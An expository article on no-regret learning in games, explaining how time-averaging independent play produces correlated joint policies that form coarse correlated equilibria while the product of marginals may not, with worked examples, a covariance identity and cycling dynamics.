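# Correlated joint policies from time-averaged no-regret learning, and where product-of-marginals analysis fails

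## Joint play, marginals, regret and equilibrium

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that deals with players who play the same game many times and adjust to past results, such as firms whose software bids in online advertising auctions, or a poker program that trains against copies of itself. Analysts usually summarise many rounds of play with an average. They can average what the players did together in each round, or average each player's behaviour separately. The two averages can have different payoffs, and one can be an equilibrium when the other is not.

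### Joint distributions and their marginals

In a finite game with n players, each player i chooses an action a_i from a finite set A_i. All players choose at the same time, and player i then receives a payoff u_i(a) that depends on the whole combination of actions a = (a_1, ..., a_n). The notation a_-i means the actions of everyone except i. A mixed strategy x_i gives the probability with which player i picks each action.

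A joint distribution μ gives a probability to every combination of the players' actions. If the players randomise independently, μ is a product distribution, meaning that the probability of a combination is the product of the individual probabilities, x_1(a_1) × ... × x_n(a_n). Most joint distributions are not product distributions. Every joint distribution has a marginal for each player, which gives the probability that the player plays each action, ignoring what the others do.

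Marginals lose information about joint play. The table below gives two joint distributions for two players who each choose a or b. The left number in each cell is its probability when (a,a) and (b,b) each have probability one half, and the right number is its probability when all four cells have probability one quarter.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 1's marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
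| **Player 1 plays a** | 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| **Player 2's marginal** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | |

Two joint distributions can have the same marginals but different payoffs. Suppose two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If they play (a,a) half the time and (b,b) half the time, they always match and each averages 1. If they play each of the four action pairs a quarter of the time, they match half the time and each averages 1/2. The product of marginals is the joint distribution that results when each player independently plays its own marginal. It is uniform in both cases, because each player plays a and b equally often.

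### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product distribution from which no player gains by deviating alone. Writing u_i(x) for player i's expected payoff when everyone plays a mixed strategy, the condition is

u_i(d, x_-i) ≤ u_i(x_i, x_-i) for every player i and every action d in A_i.

We only need to check deviations to single actions d, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is a weighted average of the payoffs of single actions. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but under standard complexity assumptions no algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every game, even if the games have only two players, as Hartline (2026) recounts in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

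The other two equilibrium concepts drop independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a publicly known joint distribution μ and privately tells each player only that player's own part. Nobody has to obey. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), no player, told its own recommended action, gains by playing another. If φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each recommended action, this means

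E_μ[u_i(φ(a_i), a_-i)] ≤ E_μ[u_i(a)] for every player i and every rule φ from A_i to A_i.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the players must make up their minds earlier. Before any recommendation arrives, each either promises to follow it or commits to some fixed action d. The condition is that no commitment to a fixed action pays better:

E_μ[u_i(d, a_-i)] ≤ E_μ[u_i(a)] for every player i and every action d in A_i.

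The CCE gap of μ is the most that any player gains by such a fixed deviation while the others keep playing μ. The gap is zero or negative exactly when μ is a CCE, and a small positive gap makes μ an approximate CCE.

A traffic light is the standard illustration, and Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, puts numbers on it. Two drivers reach a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go each gets −5. The light picks (go, stop) or (stop, go) with probability 1/2 each. A driver told to go knows that the other has a red light, and prefers 1 to 0. A driver told to stop knows that the other is coming, and prefers 0 to −5. So the light is a CE. For the coarse version, following the light earns 0.5 on average, always stopping earns 0, and always going earns half of 1 plus half of −5, which is −2.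 (Barakat's notes have 0.5 for always going, because they give the crash probability zero. The verdict is the same.)

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because the players randomise independently, so a recommendation gives a player no information about the others' actions, and every action the player uses is already a best response. Every CE is a CCE, because "play d whatever the recommendation" is one of the rules φ. Conversely, a CE or CCE that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium, because the others' actions then have the same distribution x_-i whatever player i does, and the CCE inequality becomes the Nash inequality.

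The gap between CE and CCE opens only when some player has at least three actions, as Forges and Ray (2024) note in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. They reproduce an example from the economists Moulin and Vial, in which each cell holds player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
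| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions (those worse than some alternative whatever the other player does) leaves only (Top, Left), so the only CE pays each player 3. If a mediator instead draws one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability, following the recommendations pays each player (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average. Player 1's fixed alternatives pay 8/3, 8/3 and 1, and player 2's are no better, so the diagonal is a CCE. It is not a CE, because when player 1 is told to play Bottom, player 1 knows that player 2 will play Right and prefers Top, which pays 4 instead of 2. A CCE can therefore include recommendations that a player would ignore after hearing them.

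The CE and CCE conditions are both linear in μ, so both kinds of equilibrium are easy to compute with linear programming, and any mixture of two CCEs is a CCE. Nash equilibria generally lack this mixture property. For example, the traffic light is a fifty-fifty mixture of the Nash equilibria (go, stop) and (stop, go), but is not itself a Nash equilibrium.

### Regret

Regret measures how well a player has done over many rounds, without reference to any equilibrium. Suppose the game runs for T rounds and player i uses the mixed strategy x_i^t in round t. Player i's external regret is the average payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the average payoff received:

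max over d of (1/T) Σ_t u_i(d, x_-i^t) − (1/T) Σ_t u_i(x^t).

Many papers report total regret over the T rounds, which is T times the time-averaged regret. In a four-round example with two actions, adapted from Hartline, action a has a payoff of 1 in the first two rounds and 0 in the last two, and action b has the reverse.

| Round | Payoff of a | Payoff of b | Probability of a | Probability of b | Expected payoff |
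|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | | | 1.7 |

Either fixed action would have earned 2 in total, or 0.5 per round. The player earned 1.7, or 0.425 per round, so external regret is 0.075. Regret can also be negative, because the player can switch actions between rounds while the benchmark is a single fixed action. A player who chose a twice and then b twice would have earned 1 in every round, for a regret of −0.5.

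Swap regret is the average gain from the best rule that assigns each action a replacement, possibly itself, and applies it every time the player used that action. In the table, the best rule exchanges a and b throughout. That would have earned 1/2 + 1/3 + 4/5 + 2/3 = 2.3, so swap regret is 0.6/4 = 0.15, twice the external regret. Swap regret is never negative, because the rule can leave every action unchanged, and it is never smaller than external regret. External regret uses the fixed deviations d from the definition of a CCE, and swap regret uses the replacement rules φ from the definition of a CE.

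### Multiplicative weights

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average external regret goes to zero or below, whatever the other players do. No deterministic algorithm is a no-regret learner, because an opponent who can predict its next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, which keeps average regret at 1/2 or more.

Randomising gets around this. The best-known no-regret algorithm, multiplicative weights (also called Hedge or exponential weights), works as follows for payoffs between 0 and h:

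1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Afterwards, look up what every action would have paid, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε) to the power of its payoff divided by h, and return to step 2.

The number ε is the learning rate. The probabilities in the four-round table come from this algorithm with ε = 1, so an action's weight doubles each time its payoff is 1.

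Hartline gives the guarantee in a form that shows the trade-off in choosing ε. With k actions, the algorithm's expected total payoff is at least (1 − ε) times that of the best fixed action, minus (h/ε) ln k. Over T rounds the shortfall is thus at most εhT + (h/ε) ln k. A large ε inflates the cost of overreacting to noise, and a small one inflates the cost of starting out ignorant. Setting ε = √(ln k / T) makes the two terms equal, and dividing by T gives

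expected average external regret ≤ 2h √(ln k / T).

For ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is about 0.03. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. If the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played, the variant Exp3 still has vanishing regret, with an extra factor of √k in the bound. Blum and Mansour also achieved vanishing swap regret by running one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action and combining the outputs.

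The bound holds against any opponents, including hostile ones. Better rates are possible when all the players are learners in one fixed game, because each player's payoffs then change only as fast as the others' strategies. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps each player's total regret at or below 96√n (2 + log d), regardless of how long they play, for n players with at most d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Average regret therefore shrinks like 1/T. However, the constant is large. For two players with ten actions each, the bound is about 584, and it becomes better than the multiplicative weights guarantee only after some 37,000 rounds.

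### Where the concepts came from

James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can achieve vanishing external regret. Robert Aumann introduced correlated strategies in 1974, and Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial added the version with advance commitment in 1978. According to Forges and Ray, that version got its present name, coarse correlated equilibrium, from a 2004 book by Peyton Young, after game theorists had rediscovered the concept as the "Hannan set". Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if each player best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the others, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, reached the same set with a simpler rule called regret matching.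 Each player repeats their last action or switches to another with a probability proportional to what they would have gained by always making that switch in the past. Hart and Mas-Colell did not expect this rule to produce independent play, since all the players observe and react to the same history.

### Two averages of one history

A run of T rounds leaves two candidate summaries. The time-averaged joint policy μ̄ is the mean over rounds of each round's product distribution:

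μ̄ = (1/T) Σ_t x_1^t ⊗ ... ⊗ x_n^t,

where ⊗ stands for independent play. Its marginals are the players' average strategies, x̄_i = (1/T) Σ_t x_i^t, and if everyone plays those independently, the result is the product of marginals x̄_1 ⊗ ... ⊗ x̄_n.

Suppose the two drivers meet at the crossing every day, without a light, and take turns going. Then μ̄ is the traffic light's distribution, with an average payoff of 0.5 each and an external regret of −0.5. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If both did this independently, they would crash on a quarter of the days and average −1 each, and either could gain 1 by always stopping. The marginal gap is the most a player can gain by deviating when every player independently plays its marginal, so here it is 1, while the CCE gap of μ̄ is −0.5.

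Soleymani and Piliouras point out that small external regret does not in general make the average strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium. Yet many programs, including implementations of the poker-solving method counterfactual regret minimization, store one average strategy per player, and the obvious test is to compute best responses against those averages. So for any such result, it matters which object the learning produced and which one the analyst evaluated.

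## How averaging over rounds creates correlation

The players randomise independently in each round, so players 1 and 2 play a and b together in round t with probability x_1^t(a) · x_2^t(b). The time-averaged joint policy μ̄ is the mean of these products over the rounds. The product of marginals is instead the product of the players' mean probabilities, and it equals μ̄ only in special cases.

The difference appears with two rounds. Suppose player 1 plays a with probability 0.9 in round 1 and 0.3 in round 2, while player 2 plays a with probability 0.8 and then 0.2. Averaged over the two rounds, player 1 plays a with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.5.

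| Actions | Round 1 | Round 2 | μ̄ | Product of marginals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.30 | +0.09 |
| (a,b) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| (b,a) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| (b,b) | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.09 |

Under μ̄ the players match more often than independent players with the same average strategies would. Suppose we draw one of the two rounds at random, have both players use their strategies from that round, and see player 1 play a. Player 1 is three times as likely to play a in round 1 as in round 2, so the round was round 1 with probability 0.75, and player 2 plays a with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If player 1 plays b instead, the probability that player 2 plays a is 0.275. If we knew the round, player 1's action would tell us nothing more about player 2's.

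### The covariance identity

The size of the difference has a simple formula. Write each strategy as its average plus a deviation for the round, so that x_1^t(a) = x̄_1(a) + δ_1^t(a), and likewise for player 2. The deviations average to zero over the rounds. Multiplying out gives

x_1^t(a) x_2^t(b) = x̄_1(a) x̄_2(b) + x̄_1(a) δ_2^t(b) + δ_1^t(a) x̄_2(b) + δ_1^t(a) δ_2^t(b).

Averaging over t removes the two middle terms, which leaves

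μ̄(a,b) − x̄_1(a) x̄_2(b) = (1/T) Σ_t δ_1^t(a) δ_2^t(b) = Cov_t(x_1^t(a), x_2^t(b)).

The right-hand side is the covariance over rounds between player 1's probability of a and player 2's probability of b. It is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high in the same rounds. In the example both deviations are +0.3 in round 1 and −0.3 in round 2, so the covariance is 0.09, as in the table.

In any round, a player's deviations from its average action probabilities sum to zero over its actions, so the covariances in each row and each column of the table of joint play also sum to zero. Correlation therefore shifts probability between combinations of actions without changing either marginal, and we cannot detect it from the marginals alone. A covariance between two probabilities is at most 1/4. The two drivers who take turns at the crossing reach this maximum, since (go, stop) has probability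 1/2 in μ̄ and 1/4 in the product of marginals.

Real learners can come close to such extremes. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, ran two learners for 1,000 rounds on a game with three actions per player. Each round, the learners shifted their strategies towards actions with high payoffs, using the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. The table below lists each cell's payoffs to the two players, its probability in μ̄, and its probability in the product of the marginals, calculated from μ̄.

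| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | (1, 0): 0.159, 0.112 | (0, 1): 0.178, 0.119 | (0, 0): 0.005, 0.112 |
| **Row 2** | (−1, 0): 0.003, 0.106 | (1, 0): 0.161, 0.113 | (0, 1): 0.161, 0.106 |
| **Row 3** | (0, 1): 0.164, 0.109 | (0, 0): 0.008, 0.115 | (1, 0): 0.161, 0.109 |

Neither player gets a positive payoff in three of the cells, and in one of these player 1 loses 1. The learners almost never landed in these three cells, which have a combined probability of 1.5% in μ̄. Players who independently used the same average strategies would land in them a third of the time. Both marginals are nearly uniform, so they don't reveal that the learners avoided these cells.

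### More than two players

With three players, the same expansion leaves more terms:

μ̄(a,b,c) − x̄_1(a) x̄_2(b) x̄_3(c) = x̄_1(a) Cov_t(x_2^t(b), x_3^t(c)) + x̄_2(b) Cov_t(x_1^t(a), x_3^t(c)) + x̄_3(c) Cov_t(x_1^t(a), x_2^t(b)) + (1/T) Σ_t δ_1^t(a) δ_2^t(b) δ_3^t(c).

With three players, the difference between the time-averaged joint policy and the product of its marginals is the sum of one covariance for each pair, weighted by the remaining player's average policy, and a term in which all three deviate from their averages at once. With n players, there is one term for every group of two or more, or 2^n − n − 1 in total.

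The third-order term can be large even when every pairwise covariance is zero. Suppose three players cycle through the four combinations (a,a,a), (a,b,b), (b,a,b) and (b,b,a), one per round. Any two of them play all four pairs of actions equally often, as independent players would. But (a,a,a) has probability 1/4 in μ̄ and 1/8 in the product of marginals, and (b,b,b) never occurs. So pairwise tests can miss correlation in a group of learners.

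### The round number as a hidden signal

Correlation arises in these runs even though nobody sends messages. Yu, Olshevsky and Chin (2024), in *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation*, attribute it to the agents' repeated responses to each other. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, describe the common history of play as the only "coordination device" available to players who know nothing of each other's payoffs.

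Each player's strategy in round t depends on the payoffs it saw in rounds 1 to t − 1. Those payoffs depended on what the other players did, so the strategies in round t are all reactions to the same past. For example, by the time player 1 has drifted towards action a, player 2 has had time to respond, and its strategy has moved too. The round number t determines every player's strategy, and given t the players' actions are independent. Averaging over the rounds discards t, so the strategies' common dependence on t becomes a correlation between actions.

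The round t is a common cause of both players' actions, so the actions can be correlated even if the players don't influence each other. Suppose two learners play unrelated games in which action a always has payoff 1 and b always has payoff 0, and both run multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1. Each plays a with probability 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 in the first four rounds. Over these rounds, μ̄(a,a) exceeds the product of marginals by about 0.02, because both learners were less likely to play a in the same early rounds.

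Game theorists usually model a correlated policy with an explicit random signal. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), the rule that generates the players' joint action takes a shared random variable ω as an input, and using the same ω throughout can produce any correlation between their choices. For μ̄, the signal is a shared round index drawn uniformly from 1 to T. During training, the players share this signal automatically because they all play round t at the same time, but after training they no longer share it automatically. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) likewise notes that players can sample from any single round's product policy without shared randomness but need it to play a mixture of such policies.

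### When the correlation vanishes

For two players, μ̄ is a product distribution exactly when every covariance is zero. This happens if one player never changes its strategy, because its deviations from its average strategy are then zero in every round. With more players, the same argument requires all but one to keep their strategies fixed.

The covariances also fade if the strategies converge. The early rounds, when the players' strategies were still changing, make up a shrinking share of the average, and later rounds add almost no covariance. For the two learners in unrelated games, the excess probability of (a,a) falls from 0.02 after four rounds to 0.0004 after a thousand. If all the players are no-regret learners and their strategies converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues summarize this by saying that correlation "requires cycling". That is true of lasting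 correlation, but at any finite T, a run that is converging to a Nash equilibrium still has some correlation from its early rounds.

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved that a Nash equilibrium can be stable and attracting under these algorithms only if it is strict, meaning that every player has a unique best response. Strict equilibria are always pure, so these algorithms cannot be expected to converge in a game whose only equilibria are mixed.

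Two players can both keep changing their strategies and still produce no correlation, if the changes are unrelated. Suppose their probabilities of playing a over four rounds are (0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2). High values for one player occur equally often with high and low values for the other, so every covariance is zero. Correlation requires at least two players to change their strategies, but such changes do not guarantee it, so the covariances have to be measured.

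### Pooling several training runs

Analysts often train several times with different random seeds and average the results. Like averaging over the rounds of a single run, this can create correlation, even if every run has fully converged.

Suppose two players each get 1 if they match, and that of ten runs, six settle on (a,a) and four on (b,b). Within each run the strategies stop changing, so there is essentially no correlation. When the runs are pooled, (a,a) has probability 0.6. Each player's marginal also puts 0.6 on a, so the product of marginals gives (a,a) only 0.36. The covariance is 0.24, close to the maximum. Two players who independently used the pooled marginals would mismatch 48% of the time, although no run settled on a mismatch.

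In general, if run r has weight w_r and marginals x̄_1^r and x̄_2^r, the covariance in the pool has two parts:

Σ_r w_r Cov_r(a,b) + Cov over runs of (x̄_1^r(a), x̄_2^r(b)).

The left-hand sum is the average covariance within runs. The remaining term measures whether the runs ended in different places, with the run number acting as the hidden signal. If the learners are from the family Flokas and colleagues studied and every run converges, each run ends at a single combination of actions, and all the correlation in the pool comes from differences between runs.

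Many games have several equilibria, and a strategy from one can do badly against a strategy from another. This is an old problem in game theory, and Anagnostides and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of Nash equilibrium. Averaging each player's strategy separately across runs mixes strategies from different equilibria, whereas averaging the runs' joint policies keeps together the strategies that were learned together.

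### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Although μ̄ is correlated, it is useful because no-regret learning makes it an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in any finite game, with any number of players. If every player's external regret over the T rounds is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from μ̄ to a fixed action, so μ̄ is an ε-CCE.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a player i and an action d. Since μ̄ is the mean of the rounds' distributions, any expected payoff under μ̄ is the mean of the expected payoffs in the rounds:

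E_μ̄[u_i(a)] = (1/T) Σ_t u_i(x^t)

E_μ̄[u_i(d, a_-i)] = (1/T) Σ_t u_i(d, x_-i^t).

When we subtract the upper line from the lower one and take the maximum over d, the left side is the most that player i gains by a fixed deviation from μ̄, and the right side is, by definition, player i's external regret. So if every player's regret is at most ε, the CCE gap of μ̄ is at most ε.

The two sides are equal, so the CCE gap of μ̄ is the largest external regret among the players. In the three-by-three game, player 1 averaged 0.479 and would have earned at most 0.327 with a fixed action, while player 2 averaged 0.503 and would have earned at most 0.342. Both regrets are negative, and the larger, about −0.15, is the CCE gap. Either player would therefore earn at least 0.15 less by committing to a fixed action instead of following μ̄.

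The CCE gap of μ̄ depends on the largest of the players' regrets. Anagnostides and colleagues point out in their swap-regret paper that a bound on the sum of the players' external regrets need not bound the maximum, since some regrets can be negative. For example, in a three-player game, if player 3's payoff depends only on its own action and it does not start with its best one, it loses payoff at the start that it can never recover. Its regret stays positive, and so does the CCE gap, however well the other two players do.

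The theorem lets us calculate training times from regret bounds. With ten actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the multiplicative weights bound guarantees a CCE gap of at most 0.01 after about 92,000 rounds and at most 0.001 after about 9.2 million. With the algorithm of Soleymani and Piliouras, whose total regret does not grow with T, two players need about 58,000 rounds for 0.01 and 584,000 for 0.001.

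These figures are for learners who see the expected payoff of every action. If learners see only the results of randomly drawn actions, their strategies vary from run to run. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a version of the theorem for this case with expected regret in place of regret. An expected-regret bound applies to the average of μ̄ over many training runs. The gap of a single run's μ̄ is the players' regret in that run, so a guarantee for one run needs a regret bound that holds with high probability. Multiplicative weights and a version of Exp3 have such bounds.

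By the same linearity, a player's gain from a deviation d under a pool of joint policies is the weighted average of its gains from d in the separate runs. The CCE gap of the pool is therefore at most the weighted average of the runs' gaps.

For correlated equilibria, replace the fixed action d with a rule φ that swaps each recommended action for another. The players draw independently within a round, so

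E_μ̄[u_i(φ(a_i), a_-i)] = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_a x_i^t(a) u_i(φ(a), x_-i^t),

and the best rule's average gain is player i's swap regret. If every player's swap regret is at most ε, μ̄ is an ε-approximate CE. The algorithm in the swap-regret paper of Anagnostides and colleagues keeps total swap regret on the order of log T when all players use it, so μ̄ approaches the set of correlated equilibria at a rate of log T / T.

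These results apply to μ̄. The proof uses the average over rounds of u_i(x^t), the payoff player i actually received. If the players instead draw their actions independently from their marginals, player i's payoff is u_i(x̄), which generally differs from that average because of the covariances, so the proof no longer applies. Small regret therefore does not guarantee in general that the marginals are near an equilibrium, as the example of the drivers who take turns showed. It does in some special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games.

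The theorem also holds the other players' behaviour fixed. If player 1 had played d from the start, the others would have learned something else, and external regret does not account for this. Holding their behaviour fixed is still right for evaluating deviations from μ̄, because they draw their actions from a finished policy and no longer react.

### The converse, and which equilibria learners can reach

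The equality between regret and the CCE gap also works in the other direction. Hartline shows that for any sequence of action combinations, however it was produced, the players have no external regret if and only if the frequencies of the combinations form a CCE, and no swap regret if and only if they form a CE. In his proof, a mediator picks a round at random and recommends to each player the action it took in that round. The mediator plays the role of the shared round index, and the conditions for obeying it are the same inequalities as the conditions for no regret.

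Regret does not depend on the order of the rounds, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged as long as the actions played together stay together, but shuffling each player's actions separately can change it. Suppose two players each earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise. If they alternate between (a,a) and (b,b), each earns 1 per round, while either fixed action would have earned 1/2 on average, so each player's average regret is −0.5. If they alternate between (a,b) and (b,a), each earns 0 and has an average regret of 0.5. Both histories have the same marginals, so each player's action counts alone are not enough to determine whether either player had regret.

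The frequencies of sampled actions differ slightly from μ̄, which averages the probabilities, because sampling adds noise that shrinks like 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the standard error on the frequency of any one combination of actions is at most 0.005.

The theorem puts the long-run average of no-regret play inside the set of CCEs, and one might ask whether some CCEs are out of reach. Monnot and Piliouras (2017), in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, proved that none are. For any CCE of a finite game, there are no-regret algorithms whose joint play converges to it. Their construction works as follows:

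1. Write the CCE's probabilities as multiples of 1/K, and list K combinations of actions so that each appears as often as its probability requires. (If the probabilities are irrational, fractions can approximate them as closely as desired.)
2. Give every player the list, and have them all go through it in order, over and over.
3. If anyone departs from the list, every other player abandons it for good and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm such as regret matching.

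While everyone follows the list, no player has regret over a complete pass, by the definition of a CCE, so regret can only come from the last, incomplete pass. If someone departs from the list, the ordinary algorithm keeps regret low from then on. Each player's algorithm is therefore a no-regret learner against any opponents, and when all players use these algorithms, the frequencies of play converge to the chosen CCE.

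In Moulin and Vial's three-action game, the diagonal is a CCE that pays each player 4, while the only correlated equilibrium pays 3. Players who cycle through the three diagonal cells produce this CCE on average and have an external regret of −4/3. Their swap regret is 2/3, because player 1 would have earned 2 more in every third round if it had played Top instead of Bottom, and player 2 has a similar improvement. An algorithm with vanishing swap regret could not stay on this cycle. Monnot and Piliouras note that their result carries over to correlated equilibria and such algorithms.

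All the players hold the same list and count the same rounds, so they have agreed on a correlating signal before play begins. Ordinary learners have such a signal only implicitly, and multiplicative weights includes no prior agreement on one. Even so, the theorem shows that the no-regret property alone does not rule out any CCE, including the worst one.

How much the total cost of a CCE can differ from that of a Nash equilibrium depends on the game. Monnot and Piliouras compared the players' total cost in the worst CCE with that in the worst Nash equilibrium. With two players and two actions each, the ratio is at most 2. If either player has a third action, it can be arbitrarily large. The best CCE can also beat the best Nash equilibrium by a factor approaching 3/2 in two-by-two games, and by any factor in larger ones. Such gaps are rare in games with random payoffs. Many of the millions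 of small games they generated had no gap, and larger ratios were rarer.

A particular algorithm usually reaches only some of the CCEs. In the three-by-three game above, under the best CCE by one measure, any fixed deviation lowers the deviating player's expected payoff by at least 0.208. The learners of Anagnostides and colleagues ended with a minimum reduction of about 0.15 and did not reach 0.208 from other random starting points either.

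## When learners cycle and when they settle

Correlation within a single run lasts only if the players' strategies keep moving. Whether they do depends on the game and the algorithm. A single learner with a fixed objective can measure its progress by that objective. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out, several learners generally have no single quantity that they are all improving, so their strategies can cycle.

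### Rock-paper-scissors with costly ties

Hartline illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −6, −6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −6, −6 |

Suppose the players start at (Rock, Scissors) and each best-responds to the other's last action. The winner of a round is already playing a best response, so only the loser switches.

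| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Player 2, to Paper |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Player 1, to Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | Player 2, to Rock |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | Player 1, to Paper |
| 5 | Paper | Rock | Player 2, to Scissors |
| 6 | Paper | Scissors | Player 1, to Rock |

After step 6, the players return to step 1. Over many rounds, each of the six pairs without a tie has probability 1/6, and the ties have probability 0. Independent play with the same uniform marginals would give every pair probability 1/9, so the covariance on each non-tie pair is 1/18. It does not shrink as the cycle continues.

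This joint distribution is a CE. If player 1 is told to play Paper, player 2 is equally likely to play Rock or Scissors, so Paper's average payoff is 0. Rock would average (−6 + 1)/2 = −5/2 and Scissors (−1 − 6)/2 = −7/2. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the other recommendations and for player 2. A player who always played one action would average (1 − 1 − 6)/3 = −2 per round, compared with 0 from following the recommendations, so each player's external regret is −2.

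If play starts at (Rock, Rock) instead, both players switch to Paper, then Scissors, then back to Rock, so they tie every round. The marginals are again uniform, but each player gets −6 per round. Any fixed action would have averaged −2, so each player has an external regret of 4 per round. Best-responding to the last action is therefore not a no-regret algorithm, and the average joint play over a cycle is not necessarily an equilibrium.

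Hartline also gives a CCE of this game that is not a CE. The players alternate between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), so each wins half the time and averages 0. No fixed action does better, since always playing Rock averages 0, Paper −7/2 and Scissors −5/2. But a player told to play Paper knows the other will play Scissors, so Rock would be better. Replacing Paper with Rock gains 2 every other round, so the swap regret is 1 per round.

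Several games in this literature differ only in the payoff for ties. If a tie gives each player t, a player in the six-step cycle who swaps each action for the best alternative gains (t + 1)/2 per round. The cycle is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when t is −1 or lower.

| Game, rescaled so that a win pays 1 and a loss −1 | Tie payoff | Gain from the best swap in the six-step cycle |
|---|---|---|
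| Ordinary rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley's game | −1 | 0 |
| Moulin and Vial's cyclic game | −3 | −1 |
| Hartline's game | −6 | −5/2 |

In Shapley's game, a tie is as bad as a loss. The three-by-three game in the previous section is Shapley's game with one player's payoff lowered further in one tie cell, and the cells its learners avoided are the ties.

### Cycles that get longer

Fictitious play is a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the other's action frequencies so far. In Shapley's game it cycles, and each cycle is longer than the last. In *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium*, Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues tested whether no-regret algorithms behave differently. They simulated multiplicative weights and a form of regret matching that plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret.

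Both algorithms settled on a pure Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and in a three-action coordination game, though in the coordination game it was occasionally the worse equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, the strategies cycled. The frequencies of play still approached one half, and their swings shrank from 0.02 after 1,000 rounds to 0.0075 after 10,000. In Shapley's game the cycles grew exponentially longer and the swings did not shrink, so neither the strategies nor the frequencies converged.

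Simulations of Moulin and Vial's cyclic game in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) help to explain why. The players used Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching for 20,000 rounds. In a typical run, they stayed on one pair of actions from about round 2,000 to round 4,500, while the losing player's regret for not switching slowly rose from below zero. That player switched when the regret became positive. The other player's regret then had to build up in the same way, and that player did not switch until about round 10,000, because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh.

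Long stretches may keep μ̄ moving around inside the set of CCEs. The stretch that ended at round 10,000 made up 55% of the history at that point. If each stretch is q times as long as the one before, the latest always makes up about 1 − 1/q of the history when it ends. Stopping a run at round 10,000 can therefore give a quite different joint policy from stopping it at round 20,000, though both are close to equilibrium.

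Changing the algorithm can remove the cycle. Jafari and colleagues also ran a version of multiplicative weights that repeatedly restarts from scratch, each time running slightly longer and with a lower learning rate. In Shapley's game, its frequencies of play approached the Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is uniform play, which is also where every restart begins, so the result may overstate how well the algorithm converges in general.

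### Movement without correlation

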